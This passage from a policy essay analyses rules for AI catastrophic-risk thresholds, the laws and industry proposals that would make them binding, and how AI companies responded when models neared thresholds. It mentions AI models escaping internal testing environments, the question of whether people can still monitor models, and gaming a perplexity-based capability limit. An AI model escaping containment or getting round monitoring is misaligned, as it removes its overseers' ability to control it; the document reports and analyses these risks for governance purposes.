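Comparing expected cost with expected benefit is the only one of these rules that directly counts what people lose when a useful model arrives late, but it is very permissive. At the illustrative £2 million per death used earlier, a mean risk of 0.00008 costs only £1.6 million a year, far less than a successful model earns. (ALARP would multiply this figure by a disproportion factor.) The rule also fails to give a usable answer for human extinction. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that the severity would appear infinite, so even a negligible chance would outweigh any benefit, and suggests ALARP as a solution. However, ALARP also compares the cost of a measure with the value of the harm it prevents, and no finite cost is grossly disproportionate to an infinite harm, so someone still has to set a finite value or a separate limit.

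Policy analysts use robust decision-making when they can't agree on probabilities. They list many possible futures and look for an option that does acceptably in most of them. Suppose the safeguards might stop 99%, 90% or none of the extra attacks, and the number of attackers might be as estimated or five times higher, which gives six futures. A full release of the model in the running example would stay within the limit in three of them, while a release to vetted customers that gave attackers a twentieth of the access would stay within it in all six. The method is good at finding cautious intermediate options, but the result depends on which futures the analysts include. A company could make a full release look safer by adding a dozen futures in which the safeguards work well.

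A precautionary rule puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that something is safe. The NRC applies one when nuclear plants sort their equipment by importance to safety. A part generally counts as highly important unless there is compelling evidence that it isn't. AI companies have also added safeguards when they could not rule out that a model had reached a capability threshold. Precaution works well in such cases because the consequences of a false alarm are tolerable, but it works badly as a ban because nobody can prove that the probability of harm is zero.

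Critics of precaution call this problem Pascal's mugging, in which anyone can block anything by describing a large enough disaster. Ord and colleagues answer that when an action has no plausible way of causing the disaster, such as dropping a pencil, not doing it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is true of many forecasts for AI in general, but not of a single model that adds a risk of 3 in 100,000. To apply precaution to one release, a company would have to say what counts as ruling the danger out. If it requires 95% confidence that the risk is below the limit, the rule becomes a cap on the 95th percentile of the risk estimate.

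For a numeric limit, a cap on the mean is probably the best default, provided the calculation includes an explicit chance that the argument behind the estimate is flawed. If the mean is below the limit but the 95th percentile is above it, the company should start with a limited release. Precaution makes more sense for disasters so large or unfamiliar that no evidence could change the estimate much.

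### When waiting is worth it

A company can also postpone the decision and gather more evidence. This is worthwhile if the evidence could change the decision and the likely reduction in risk justifies the delay. In a simplified example, there is an 80% chance that a model's safeguards work and it adds 0.00002 to annual risk, and a 20% chance that they don't and it adds 0.0003. The mean is 0.000076, so a cap on the mean at or above that level would allow an immediate release.

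Suppose a three-month red-teaming exercise would detect 90% of bad safeguards and wrongly reject 5% of good ones. If the model passed, the chance that its safeguards were bad would fall from 20% to less than 3%, and the mean risk estimate would fall to 0.000027. The exercise would delay release by three months whatever the result, and there would be a 4% chance of holding back a model with good safeguards. A developer that ignored the option of waiting would accept nearly three times as much risk to release three months earlier.

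Delaying a release achieves little without a useful test to run in the meantime. Releasing a model and watching for disasters also achieves little, because a year without one is likely even if the model is dangerous. The NRC expects nuclear plants to monitor for earlier signs of trouble, such as equipment that is wearing out, and wants staff to detect them long before the public is in danger. An AI company could similarly track how often people get past its filters and how quickly it notices when they do.

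Waiting is most valuable when a mistake is hard to reverse, as it is when a model's weights are published. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects slower, phased changes when uncertainty is high. For a hosted AI model, a phased release would let the company learn from real use while fewer people had access, as long as it was willing to stop the rollout.

### Whether such uncertain numbers are worth stating

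An estimate with a range this wide is still a better basis for a decision than executives' judgement, though some people conclude that it is worthless. *Big Bang, Low Bar* answers them with the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, where the engineers who gave warnings also had no large statistical trials to draw on. Experts' probabilities are often imprecise and disputed, but there is nothing better to use when a choice is unavoidable and doing nothing is one of the options.

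Decisions also imply a risk estimate even when nobody states one. Suppose executives reject a filter that would cost £1 million a year and halve the added risk of an attack that kills 10,000 people. At £2 million per death, preventing one attack is worth £20 billion. If the executives weighed only costs and benefits, rejecting the filter makes sense only if the added risk is below 1 in 10,000 per year. If they also pay £5 million a year for a security measure that would halve the same risk, that makes sense only if the risk is above 1 in 2,000 per year. The two decisions can't both be right, but people are unlikely to notice the contradiction unless someone does the calculation.

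A numerical risk estimate can look more certain than it is. Ziosi and colleagues warn that structured safety arguments may create a false sense of safety because they can't rule out risks that nobody has thought of. But a limit can be reasonable even when nobody can prove that a system meets it. The aviation limit of one failure in a billion hours sounds extremely strict, but Littlewood and Strigini note that it still implies about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. They concluded that nobody could yet show that complex software met such a requirement, and that engineering practice had to take this into account.

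## Laws and agreements that make thresholds binding

A company can adopt a careful limit and release rule, then ignore both when a valuable model fails to meet them. Whether it can do this without consequences depends on who else has power over the release. The EU, California and New York have passed laws that require AI companies to write thresholds of some kind. In the last months of 2026, the White House and several AI companies added agreements and proposals.

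### Five tests of a binding threshold

A threshold is hard to evade if it passes five tests:

1. Its authors wrote it down before anyone knew the result.
2. Someone independent of the developer measures the result.
3. The rule states what must happen when a model crosses the threshold.
4. The rule names an enforcer with the power to make that happen.
5. Weakening the threshold costs the developer something, such as a public explanation or a regulator's consent.

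Each test blocks a way for a company to avoid its threshold. Without these tests, the company in the running example, whose model scored 40% against a trigger of 30%, could claim that it had always meant 45%, or hire a more lenient tester. It could also hold a review and release the model anyway, knowing that nobody has the power to object, or rewrite the policy. Voluntary company policies leave at least the last two options open, because the company enforces its own policy and can change it.

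The fifth test applies only to weakening. A regulator who learns that a threshold is too loose should be able to tighten it quickly.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU has the strongest of the laws now in force. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) sets out one way to comply. The Code's chapter on safety and security covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation. For each risk, a company that signs the Code agrees to:

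- define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, at least one of which its model has not yet reached
- say which safeguards it expects to need at each tier
- compare the model with the tiers, leaving a safety margin
- go ahead with development, release or use only if it finds the risk acceptable

A company may include probability estimates in its tiers, and may use other acceptance criteria if tiers don't suit the risk.

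The Code provides most of a release rule, but each company sets the numbers. One company could put a tier at a planning score of 30% and accept an added risk of 1 in 10,000 per year, while a rival could choose 60% and 1 in 1,000. The Code's wording allows both, as long as each company justifies its choice to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. Companies that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while others must show this some other way. Both have the same legal duty to assess and reduce systemic risk.

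Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce that duty. It can demand documents, test a model itself, require safeguards, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission has real enforcement power, but it could find a case hard to prove. If a company set a lax risk tier, the Commission would have to argue that the tier was unreasonable, even though expert estimates can differ by a factor of ten. It would be much easier to show that a company had broken a clear tier of its own. Companies therefore have a reason to write vague tiers, and the AI Office can prevent this only by rejecting those tiers when it first sees them.

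The Code is stronger on independent measurement. Signatories must normally let qualified outside evaluators test a model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or no suitable evaluator is available. They can change their tiers but must explain the changes to the AI Office.

### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anthropic endorsed the bill and called that figure an acceptable starting point, but warned that it could miss some powerful models. The law's main duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, who must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic capabilities. Developers choose these thresholds themselves, as they do in the EU.

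The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. These figures set how severe a harm must be for the law to cover it, but they don't limit how likely that harm may be.

The British limit on societal risk uses almost the same number of deaths, 50 or more, but adds a maximum frequency of 1 in 5,000 per year. If HSE removed the frequency, nobody could tell whether a chemical plant complied.

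California's statute uses the word "material" instead of such a frequency. With safeguards, the model in the running example adds 3 in 100,000 to the yearly probability of an attack that kills 10,000 people. The statute doesn't settle whether that risk is material. The developer could argue that it isn't because the attack is so unlikely, and a critic could argue that it is because the attack would kill 200 times as many people as the definition requires.

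California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. The EU's maximum fine for a company with a turnover of $50 billion (an illustrative figure) would be $1.5 billion. The California law gives the state no power to stop a release. A company that changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, so a developer whose test result would meet a trigger could raise that trigger before explaining why.

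SB 53 still improves on a voluntary policy because a company can now be penalised for breaking a published promise. Anthropic also argued that mandatory disclosure would stop companies from cutting back their safety programmes to compete. But the law enforces only what a company has promised, so here too companies face the least risk if their promises are vague.

New York came closer to a ban. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The ban didn't specify a probability either, but it did specify a level of harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act after she and legislators agreed on amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to California's.

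The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers will have to publish and follow a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee these developers. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

### The White House accord

The main federal instrument is a set of promises, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Amodei writes that the accord recommended steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee.

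Without a standard, an evaluator can report what a company does but not whether it is enough. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) notes that the administration's "morally binding" pact relies largely on companies policing themselves.

Embedded evaluators could still prove useful. If Congress later set a limit, people who already knew the companies' systems could check it much sooner.

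### When a court could block a model

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Unlike the state laws, it would let the government stop a model. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government could do so only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, involved more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, and came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. Officials would also have to establish that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, according to Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026).

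The process would start with an evaluator registered with the Commerce Department. The developer could pay the evaluator, provided the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it. The department would then ask a federal court in Washington to block the model, and no other agency could suspend the model.

According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, the department would need its own detailed case to block a model, separate from the evaluator's findings, and the court would defer to neither. The judge would have to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft doesn't require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

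The word "imminent" is the hardest to apply. Without safeguards, the model in the running example raises the annual probability of an attack that would kill 10,000 people by 3 in 10,000. That increase is three times the company's own limit, and the attack is far more severe than the bill requires, but nobody could call it imminent. It might become imminent when a particular group was about to release a pathogen, but by then blocking the model would probably achieve nothing.

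Congress could replace "imminent" with a probability, but the outcome of most cases would then depend on the burden of proof. Suppose the law set a limit of 1 in 10,000 per year, and the department tried to block the same model with its safeguards in place. On the analysts' figures, there is a 19% chance that the true risk is above the limit. The department would lose if it had to show that the risk was more likely than not above the limit, but on the same evidence the developer would lose if it had to show with 95% confidence that the risk was below it.

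Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the draft in a statement that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes. He argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, so courts should apply a meaningful standard, but not one so high that the government could never use the power. He said that the figures of 50 people and $1 billion came directly from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them.

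Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that officials should be able to take down a dangerous model before arguing about it, because some mistakes with AI are permanent. He says the government already does this, but without a formal procedure. Both concerns are reasonable, and a short automatic hold followed by a quick court hearing would largely address them. A few weeks of lost sales are much easier to repair than the harm from a wrongful release.

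Critics also objected that Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from July 2026, would set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. The draft would also override state laws such as SB 53 and RAISE. Only Congress could then tighten the rules, so a lax threshold would be hard to correct. Hashim credits the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on models that escape containment.

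The draft was also weaker than Anthropic's policy framework from June. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company wrote that government should be able to block or deter models that pose a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", and did not mention imminence. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* adds that the framework tied fines to a company's global revenue and raised them for repeated violations. After the criticism, Cimino promised to revise the wording on state laws.

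### Powers that governments would hold in advance

By the end of November, Amodei had gone further and proposed that government should be able to block a model's release, or even a company's internal training and use of it, if the model presents "an unacceptable risk to the public" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Government agencies or evaluators they license would test the models. He also wanted a well-defined administrative process, to avoid arbitrary and secretive decisions.

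Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supports the power to block but doubts that any process can avoid contested judgement calls while risk assessment is so immature. His concern applies to the word "unacceptable", which is no more precise than "material" or "significant" until somebody defines it with a number or a described capability.

One of Amodei's other proposals avoids the problem by setting a waiting period instead of a risk limit. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. An inspector can check that the company waited without estimating any probabilities, although someone still has to decide when a model is "significantly" more capable. Lifland's group estimates, with high uncertainty, that the rule would delay the full automation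 of AI research by only about two months.

Amodei also wants federal law mainly to set minimum standards that states could exceed, and he would keep companies liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care even if they had complied with the law. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees on both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Liability would help if a threshold turned out to be too loose, because a company that met it could still be held liable. But a court can award damages only after the harm, and no AI company could pay for a disaster that killed a million people.

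Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) asks governments to require public testing of the most advanced models before release. It proposes legislation that would give officials escalating powers before they are needed. Officials would first demand more information, testing, safeguards or monitoring, and could then restrict access to computing power or put a capability under stronger public control. Autonomous AI research would face its own graduated limits. Microsoft also calls for a debate on whether the most dangerous capabilities should be off-limits altogether.

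Graduated powers suit uncertain estimates better than a single power to ban, because an official with weak evidence can take a mild measure. But officials may keep to the mildest measures because nobody sues them over those. To prevent this, the law would have to say which findings require a stronger measure, and Microsoft's summary doesn't list any.

### A limit measured by perplexity

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose that AI companies agree among themselves to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before its models passed each limit. OpenAI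 says companies need shared rules so that cautious ones don't fall behind.

The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For each word (or piece of a word) in a test passage, the model assigns a probability to the one that actually comes next. If those probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, then:

perplexity = e^(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

If a model gives the correct words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, the same as if it had chosen evenly among four words each time. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity.

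OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ". Calculating it takes little computation, and companies could compare results if they used the same text and counted words the same way. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) reports that industry limits on AI development might be based only partly on perplexity.

A limit on perplexity alone would miss much of what makes a model capable. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at solving problems without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a company could stay within the limit while its models grew more dangerous. The limit might even push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

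A company could also easily game the score. Suppose a model gives every correct word a probability of 1/2, for a perplexity of 2. Its developer could adjust the output to give the correct word 1/4 and spread the rest thinly over thousands of wrong words. The perplexity would double to 4, but the model would still rank the correct word first and be just as useful. An independent tester with full access to the model might notice, which is another reason for the second test.

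Perplexity is also only distantly related to harm. OpenAI says the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Somebody would have to find the perplexity score at which monitoring fails, but monitoring might fail for one model and still work for another with the same score. This is the same problem as deriving a test score from a risk limit, except that perplexity is an even less specific test.

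Constantin notes that the proposal also sets no initial limit, names no one to check compliance and includes no penalty. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is harsh for a first proposal, but accurate in that the proposal would forbid nothing today.

The table applies the five tests to these instruments:

| | Written before the result | Independent measurement | Stated consequence | Enforcer | Cost of weakening |
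|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Act and Code | Yes, by the company | Usually | No release if the company finds the risk unacceptable | European Commission | An explanation to the AI Office |
| California and New York | Yes, by the company | Optional | Whatever the company promised | State authorities | A published explanation |
| White House accord | No risk limit | Recommended, not required | None | None | Low, since it is voluntary |
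| Anthropic's draft bill | Severity only | Evaluators whom the developer may pay | A court may block the model | Commerce Department, through a court | An act of Congress |
| Microsoft's paper | Not yet | Government testers | A ladder of measures | Government | Not stated |
| OpenAI's proposal | Not yet | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

None of these instruments sets a maximum probability for any harm.

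### Who should set the limit

Developers know better than legislators what their models can do, how customers use them and which safeguards are failing, and they can revise a policy within weeks. A legislature might take years, and by then its threshold might be based on an older kind of model. The draft bill copied figures from a law barely a year old, and its sponsor already thinks they need to be reviewed.

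Companies also have reason to fear that a government able to block any model it considers unacceptable might use that power to punish a developer it dislikes. Hashim reads Anthropic's draft as written by a company that "a capricious executive branch" had targeted.

The case for having a public body set risk limits starts from the value judgements involved. Participants in the OECD's expert meeting said that thresholds are full of such judgements, and that expressing thresholds as numbers can hide this. An engineer can say that a filter stops nine-tenths of the extra attacks, but technical skill can't settle whether a useful product is worth a 3 in 100,000 yearly chance of 10,000 deaths. Most of the people who would die are outside the company, which is why Koessler and colleagues would ideally give the choice to a regulator. Lifland admits that government control has many huge problems but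 still prefers it to trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

Developers' greater knowledge of their systems is also a weaker reason to let them set thresholds than it seems, because a regulator can obtain that knowledge. Evaluators embedded at a developer would see most of what its own staff see. Microsoft wants governments to build on the industry's standards and expertise but keep authority over requirements and major decisions. British safety law already divides the work this way. The regulator publishes limits, and the operator has to show that it meets them.

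Concern about arbitrary power is a good reason to publish a numerical limit. A limit of 1 in 10,000 per year restrains officials as well as companies, because a developer could go to court with an estimate and argue that it had met the limit. If the law instead prohibited "unacceptable" risk, the developer could argue only that the officials' judgment was wrong. The two sides would still dispute the estimate, so the law would also have to specify who bears the burden of proof and whether the limit applies to the mean or to the pessimistic end of the estimated range.

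A public body should set the limit after consulting the people exposed to the risk, and developers should propose the triggers and safeguards for staying within it. Evaluators should need a licence, and developers should not be able to choose freely among them. A national limit would still bind only companies within that country's jurisdiction. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the US lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement.

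## What AI companies did when models reached a threshold

No public body has yet set such a limit, so companies have decided for themselves what to do when a model might have reached one of their thresholds. Anthropic and OpenAI made five major decisions about dangerous models between May 2025 and November 2026. Only the first two were clearly based on a written threshold.

### Dangers that nobody could rule out

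In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards than it had used before. The threshold for these safeguards was the ability to help people with basic technical training make a biological or similar weapon. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had this ability, but had not established that it did.

Anthropic's policy at the time had, since October 2024, required an affirmative case that a model was far enough below each threshold. If staff could not make that case, the safeguards applied, and the company had promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate ones. The threshold determined this decision because the burden of proof fell on whoever wanted to do without the safeguards.

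Anthropic also had plans ready, having described four layers of protection against misuse seven months earlier. Access controls would depend on who was using the model. Classifiers would check requests in real time and score each answer as the model wrote it. In a slower layer, a cheap model could scan conversations and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one. Staff would look for successful jailbreaks and retrain the classifiers to stop them. To protect the weights, the company planned to require several people's approval for access and to plant fake weights as bait for intruders.

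Two months later, OpenAI gave its first High designation in biology to ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and carry out tasks. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon, but treated it as High as a precaution. OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misuse before release, and the company released the agent with them.

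In both cases, obeying the threshold put a fairly small burden on the company. A false alarm would have meant extra work and some blocked questions from legitimate biologists, but the company could still sell the product. Neither case tested whether a company would obey a threshold that kept a valuable model off the market.

### Models held back without a threshold

In April 2026, Anthropic kept a valuable model, Claude Mythos Preview, off the general market because it was so good at hacking. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, which could use it to secure their software. In June, the company made a model of the same class generally available, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

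No capability threshold required Anthropic to restrict the model, because none of the four in its policy covers cyberattacks. A revision that took effect on April 2 made it clearer that the company could pause whenever it thought that appropriate. The policy therefore allowed the restriction but set no conditions for imposing or lifting it, so an outsider could not have used the policy to work out how good the June safeguards had to be. OpenAI's framework does have cybersecurity thresholds, so a similar OpenAI model would have raised the question of whether it had reached one.

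In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had a stronger internal model, "Model 2", which it did not plan to release. The company's policy requires Risk Reports to cover internal models that could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier models, including any used for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The policy did not forbid releasing Model 2. In its August report, the company judged that its research had not accelerated enough to meet the threshold for automated research.

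Keeping a model inside the company prevents outsiders from misusing it, as long as nobody steals the weights. It does much less to reduce the risks from misalignment and automated research, because those can arise while the company's own staff use the model. Withholding Model 2 would therefore have been a poor response if the model had reached the automated-research threshold.

### A threshold met by expectation

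The threshold at issue in the autumn covers both replacing all of Anthropic's researchers and doubling the pace of AI progress.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and US law makes a company liable for misleading statements in its prospectus. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the relevant paragraph. On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On November 2, it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it said it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models. It also deleted a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

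According to the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, however, Anthropic did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and did not think it was close to replacing the whole research staff.

The two statements are compatible because the system card covers one model, while the prospectus covers the pace of progress across models. The policy allows Anthropic to count a doubling it observes or expects. The new pace must be double both the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.

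Suppose that capabilities would improve by 10 points a year without AI's help, and that the fastest sustained pace in the past was 12. The threshold is then 24 points a year. If progress is now 18 points a year, the company is below the threshold based on observed progress alone. But if it expects its next models to raise the pace to 26, it can declare the threshold met today, provided that automation plausibly explains much of the increase and further acceleration seems likely.

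Counting expected progress is sensible when evidence comes late. Zinner points out that by the time a benchmark shows faster progress, researchers have already done the work that produced it. A company that waited for the benchmark might take precautions a model generation too late.

Outsiders cannot easily check a company's expectations about future models. METR, which saw the unredacted August report, calculated from Anthropic's own figures that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97. It thought the company might plausibly have crossed the threshold by July 15, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. They could debate that question using existing data, but in the November filing Anthropic did not name the future models it had in mind or say how much acceleration it expected and when. METR reports that Anthropic's redactions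 also prevented METR from sharing forecasts for future models. Anthropic says it removed information that could help other developers speed up.

Investors learned of the determination from Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which offered 825 million shares at an expected price of $70 to $78, or roughly $58 billion to $64 billion in total. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so for at least two days the prospectus was the main public source for one of the company's most important safety findings. The policy requires Anthropic to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed, but it sets no deadline for announcing that the overall pace of progress has met a threshold.

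### What Anthropic delayed in November

Amodei announced several delays on November 30, and news reports mixed them up. Anthropic delayed both training and release, but for different reasons and periods:

| What Anthropic held back | For how long | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | To improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment |
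| General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers improve, with no date | The classifiers were not good enough for more capable models |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | No period given | To continue testing and strengthen monitoring and controls |

The six-week pause applies only to pretraining, the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the paragraph that gives this figure. CyberScoop applied the six weeks to the public release of the latest model, although it also quoted Amodei's separate description of the other two delays. The headline of *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) refers to a release, but the article describes a delay in training. Two other reports were correct but incomplete. *Anthropic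 is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported the release pause, and *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reported the training delay.

Anthropic may extend the pretraining delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will also try waiting 14 days before using the model in research to make future models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. According to Nolan, Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

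It is hard to tell how much the delays set companies back. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, so investors apparently did not expect serious harm to the business. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. If so, the pause might barely slow the company down. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause, since Amodei had announced it so publicly.

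Outsiders could settle the question by comparing the company's training schedule from before the decision with the computing power it used afterward. Evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture now work inside Anthropic and might be able to do this if Anthropic lets them see the records and publish the answer.

### Whether the policy required a delay

The policy almost certainly did not require any of these delays. It commits Anthropic to a delay only when the company has a clear lead, or when all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match.

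It is hard for a company to claim a clear lead if, as Amodei said, US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Claiming that every competitor has strong safety measures is also hard, because models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped from internal testing environments over the summer, according to CyberScoop.

Outside these situations, Anthropic's plans for the threshold under the policy are to pursue ambitious security research, log all critical AI development work, use AI to search the logs for threats, and systematically test its models' alignment. The policy recommends a much higher standard for the industry as a whole, which is that a developer should be able to argue strongly that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access, including the chief executive, could not use its models to help cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise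 to meet this standard on its own, or to stop work until it does.

Amodei calls the company's actions voluntary and unilateral. In the paragraph on pretraining, he refers to "a higher standard of alignment and security" and says that no safety or security incident prompted the decision, but he does not mention the threshold. In September, two months before the determination, he had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing risks could keep up.

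The threshold may still have influenced the delay. Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold the same month the delay began, and the delay is meant to improve security and alignment, which are also part of the policy's plans for that threshold. But the evidence better fits the explanation that Anthropic's leaders had already decided to slow down and would probably have done so without the determination.

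The October prospectus did not make the delay easy to predict either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, took it to mean that, apart from accepting embedded evaluators, Anthropic would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. He also noted that the company told investors it would lose to rivals unless it succeeded in using AI models to improve their successors. A month later, Anthropic announced a delay of its own. Lifland called the essay a step in the right direction but wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international slowdown.

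### How Anthropic changed its thresholds

In November, Anthropic did more than its policy required, but over the previous two years it had also reduced those requirements. It publishes a log of these changes with its reasons for them.

The first version of Anthropic's policy set a threshold for autonomous replication, roughly a model's ability to copy itself to other computers and keep running without human help. A model that reached it would have needed stronger safeguards. In October 2024, Anthropic turned the threshold into a "checkpoint", which leads to more testing and faster preparation of safeguards but does not trigger them automatically. The company explained that it had originally wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and that it now believed the abilities it had first considered did not call for ASL-3.

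The same revision followed a review of the policy's first year, in which Anthropic found four ways in which it had fallen short:

- It had completed its latest tests three days after a three-month deadline. The new policy allowed six months.
- Some tests were not designed to establish the required safety margin, a sixfold increase in scale. The new policy asked for informal estimates instead.
- Staff had replaced some of the specified tests of autonomy without updating the policy. The new policy no longer specified the tests in advance.
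- Some tests had left out basic ways of getting the best performance from a model. Staff began to track such gaps systematically.

Only the last of the four led to stricter practice. Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk, and a test that is three days late but better designed may well be the safer choice. Still, a company that relaxes a rule after failing to meet it should explain why the rule was wrong, not just why it was inconvenient. Anthropic did explain this. It found that the three-month deadline led teams to prioritise frequent tests over thorough ones, and that nobody could yet confidently predict the right safety margin.

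In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models that needed the level below. It explained that capability thresholds do not come in neat groups, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Two months later, it reached the safety level ASL-3 for the first time. The old promise would have required it to define the tests for the next level by then.

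On May 14, 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. It had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under the influence of a foreign state. Anthropic argued that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards. It said this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak that worked on every kind of request than through theft, and that relatively few employees could steal the weights.

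That argument is plausible, but its strength depends on numbers the company did not give. In the earlier example, a 2.2% chance that every attacker would have the stolen weights for a whole year would use up the entire risk limit. So even a few capable employees could matter a great deal if one of them might publish the weights.

Anthropic revised the automated-research threshold twice in 2026, after rewriting the whole policy in February. The February wording referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one, which some people could read as doubling researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic clarified that AI capabilities as a whole had to improve twice as fast, which is usually harder to achieve. If AI lets every researcher do twice as much but the company has no more computing power for experiments, progress might speed up by only 50%.

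In July, Anthropic added that the threshold would not be met if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if it would have been much slower without AI. Suppose a chip shortage would have cut progress to 40% of its normal pace, and AI tools restored it to normal. Progress would be two and a half times as fast as it would have been without AI, but the company would still be below the threshold. Anthropic explained that the threshold was meant to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, in which each advance speeds up the next, and that it had "proven difficult to operationalize".

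### Learning or moving the line

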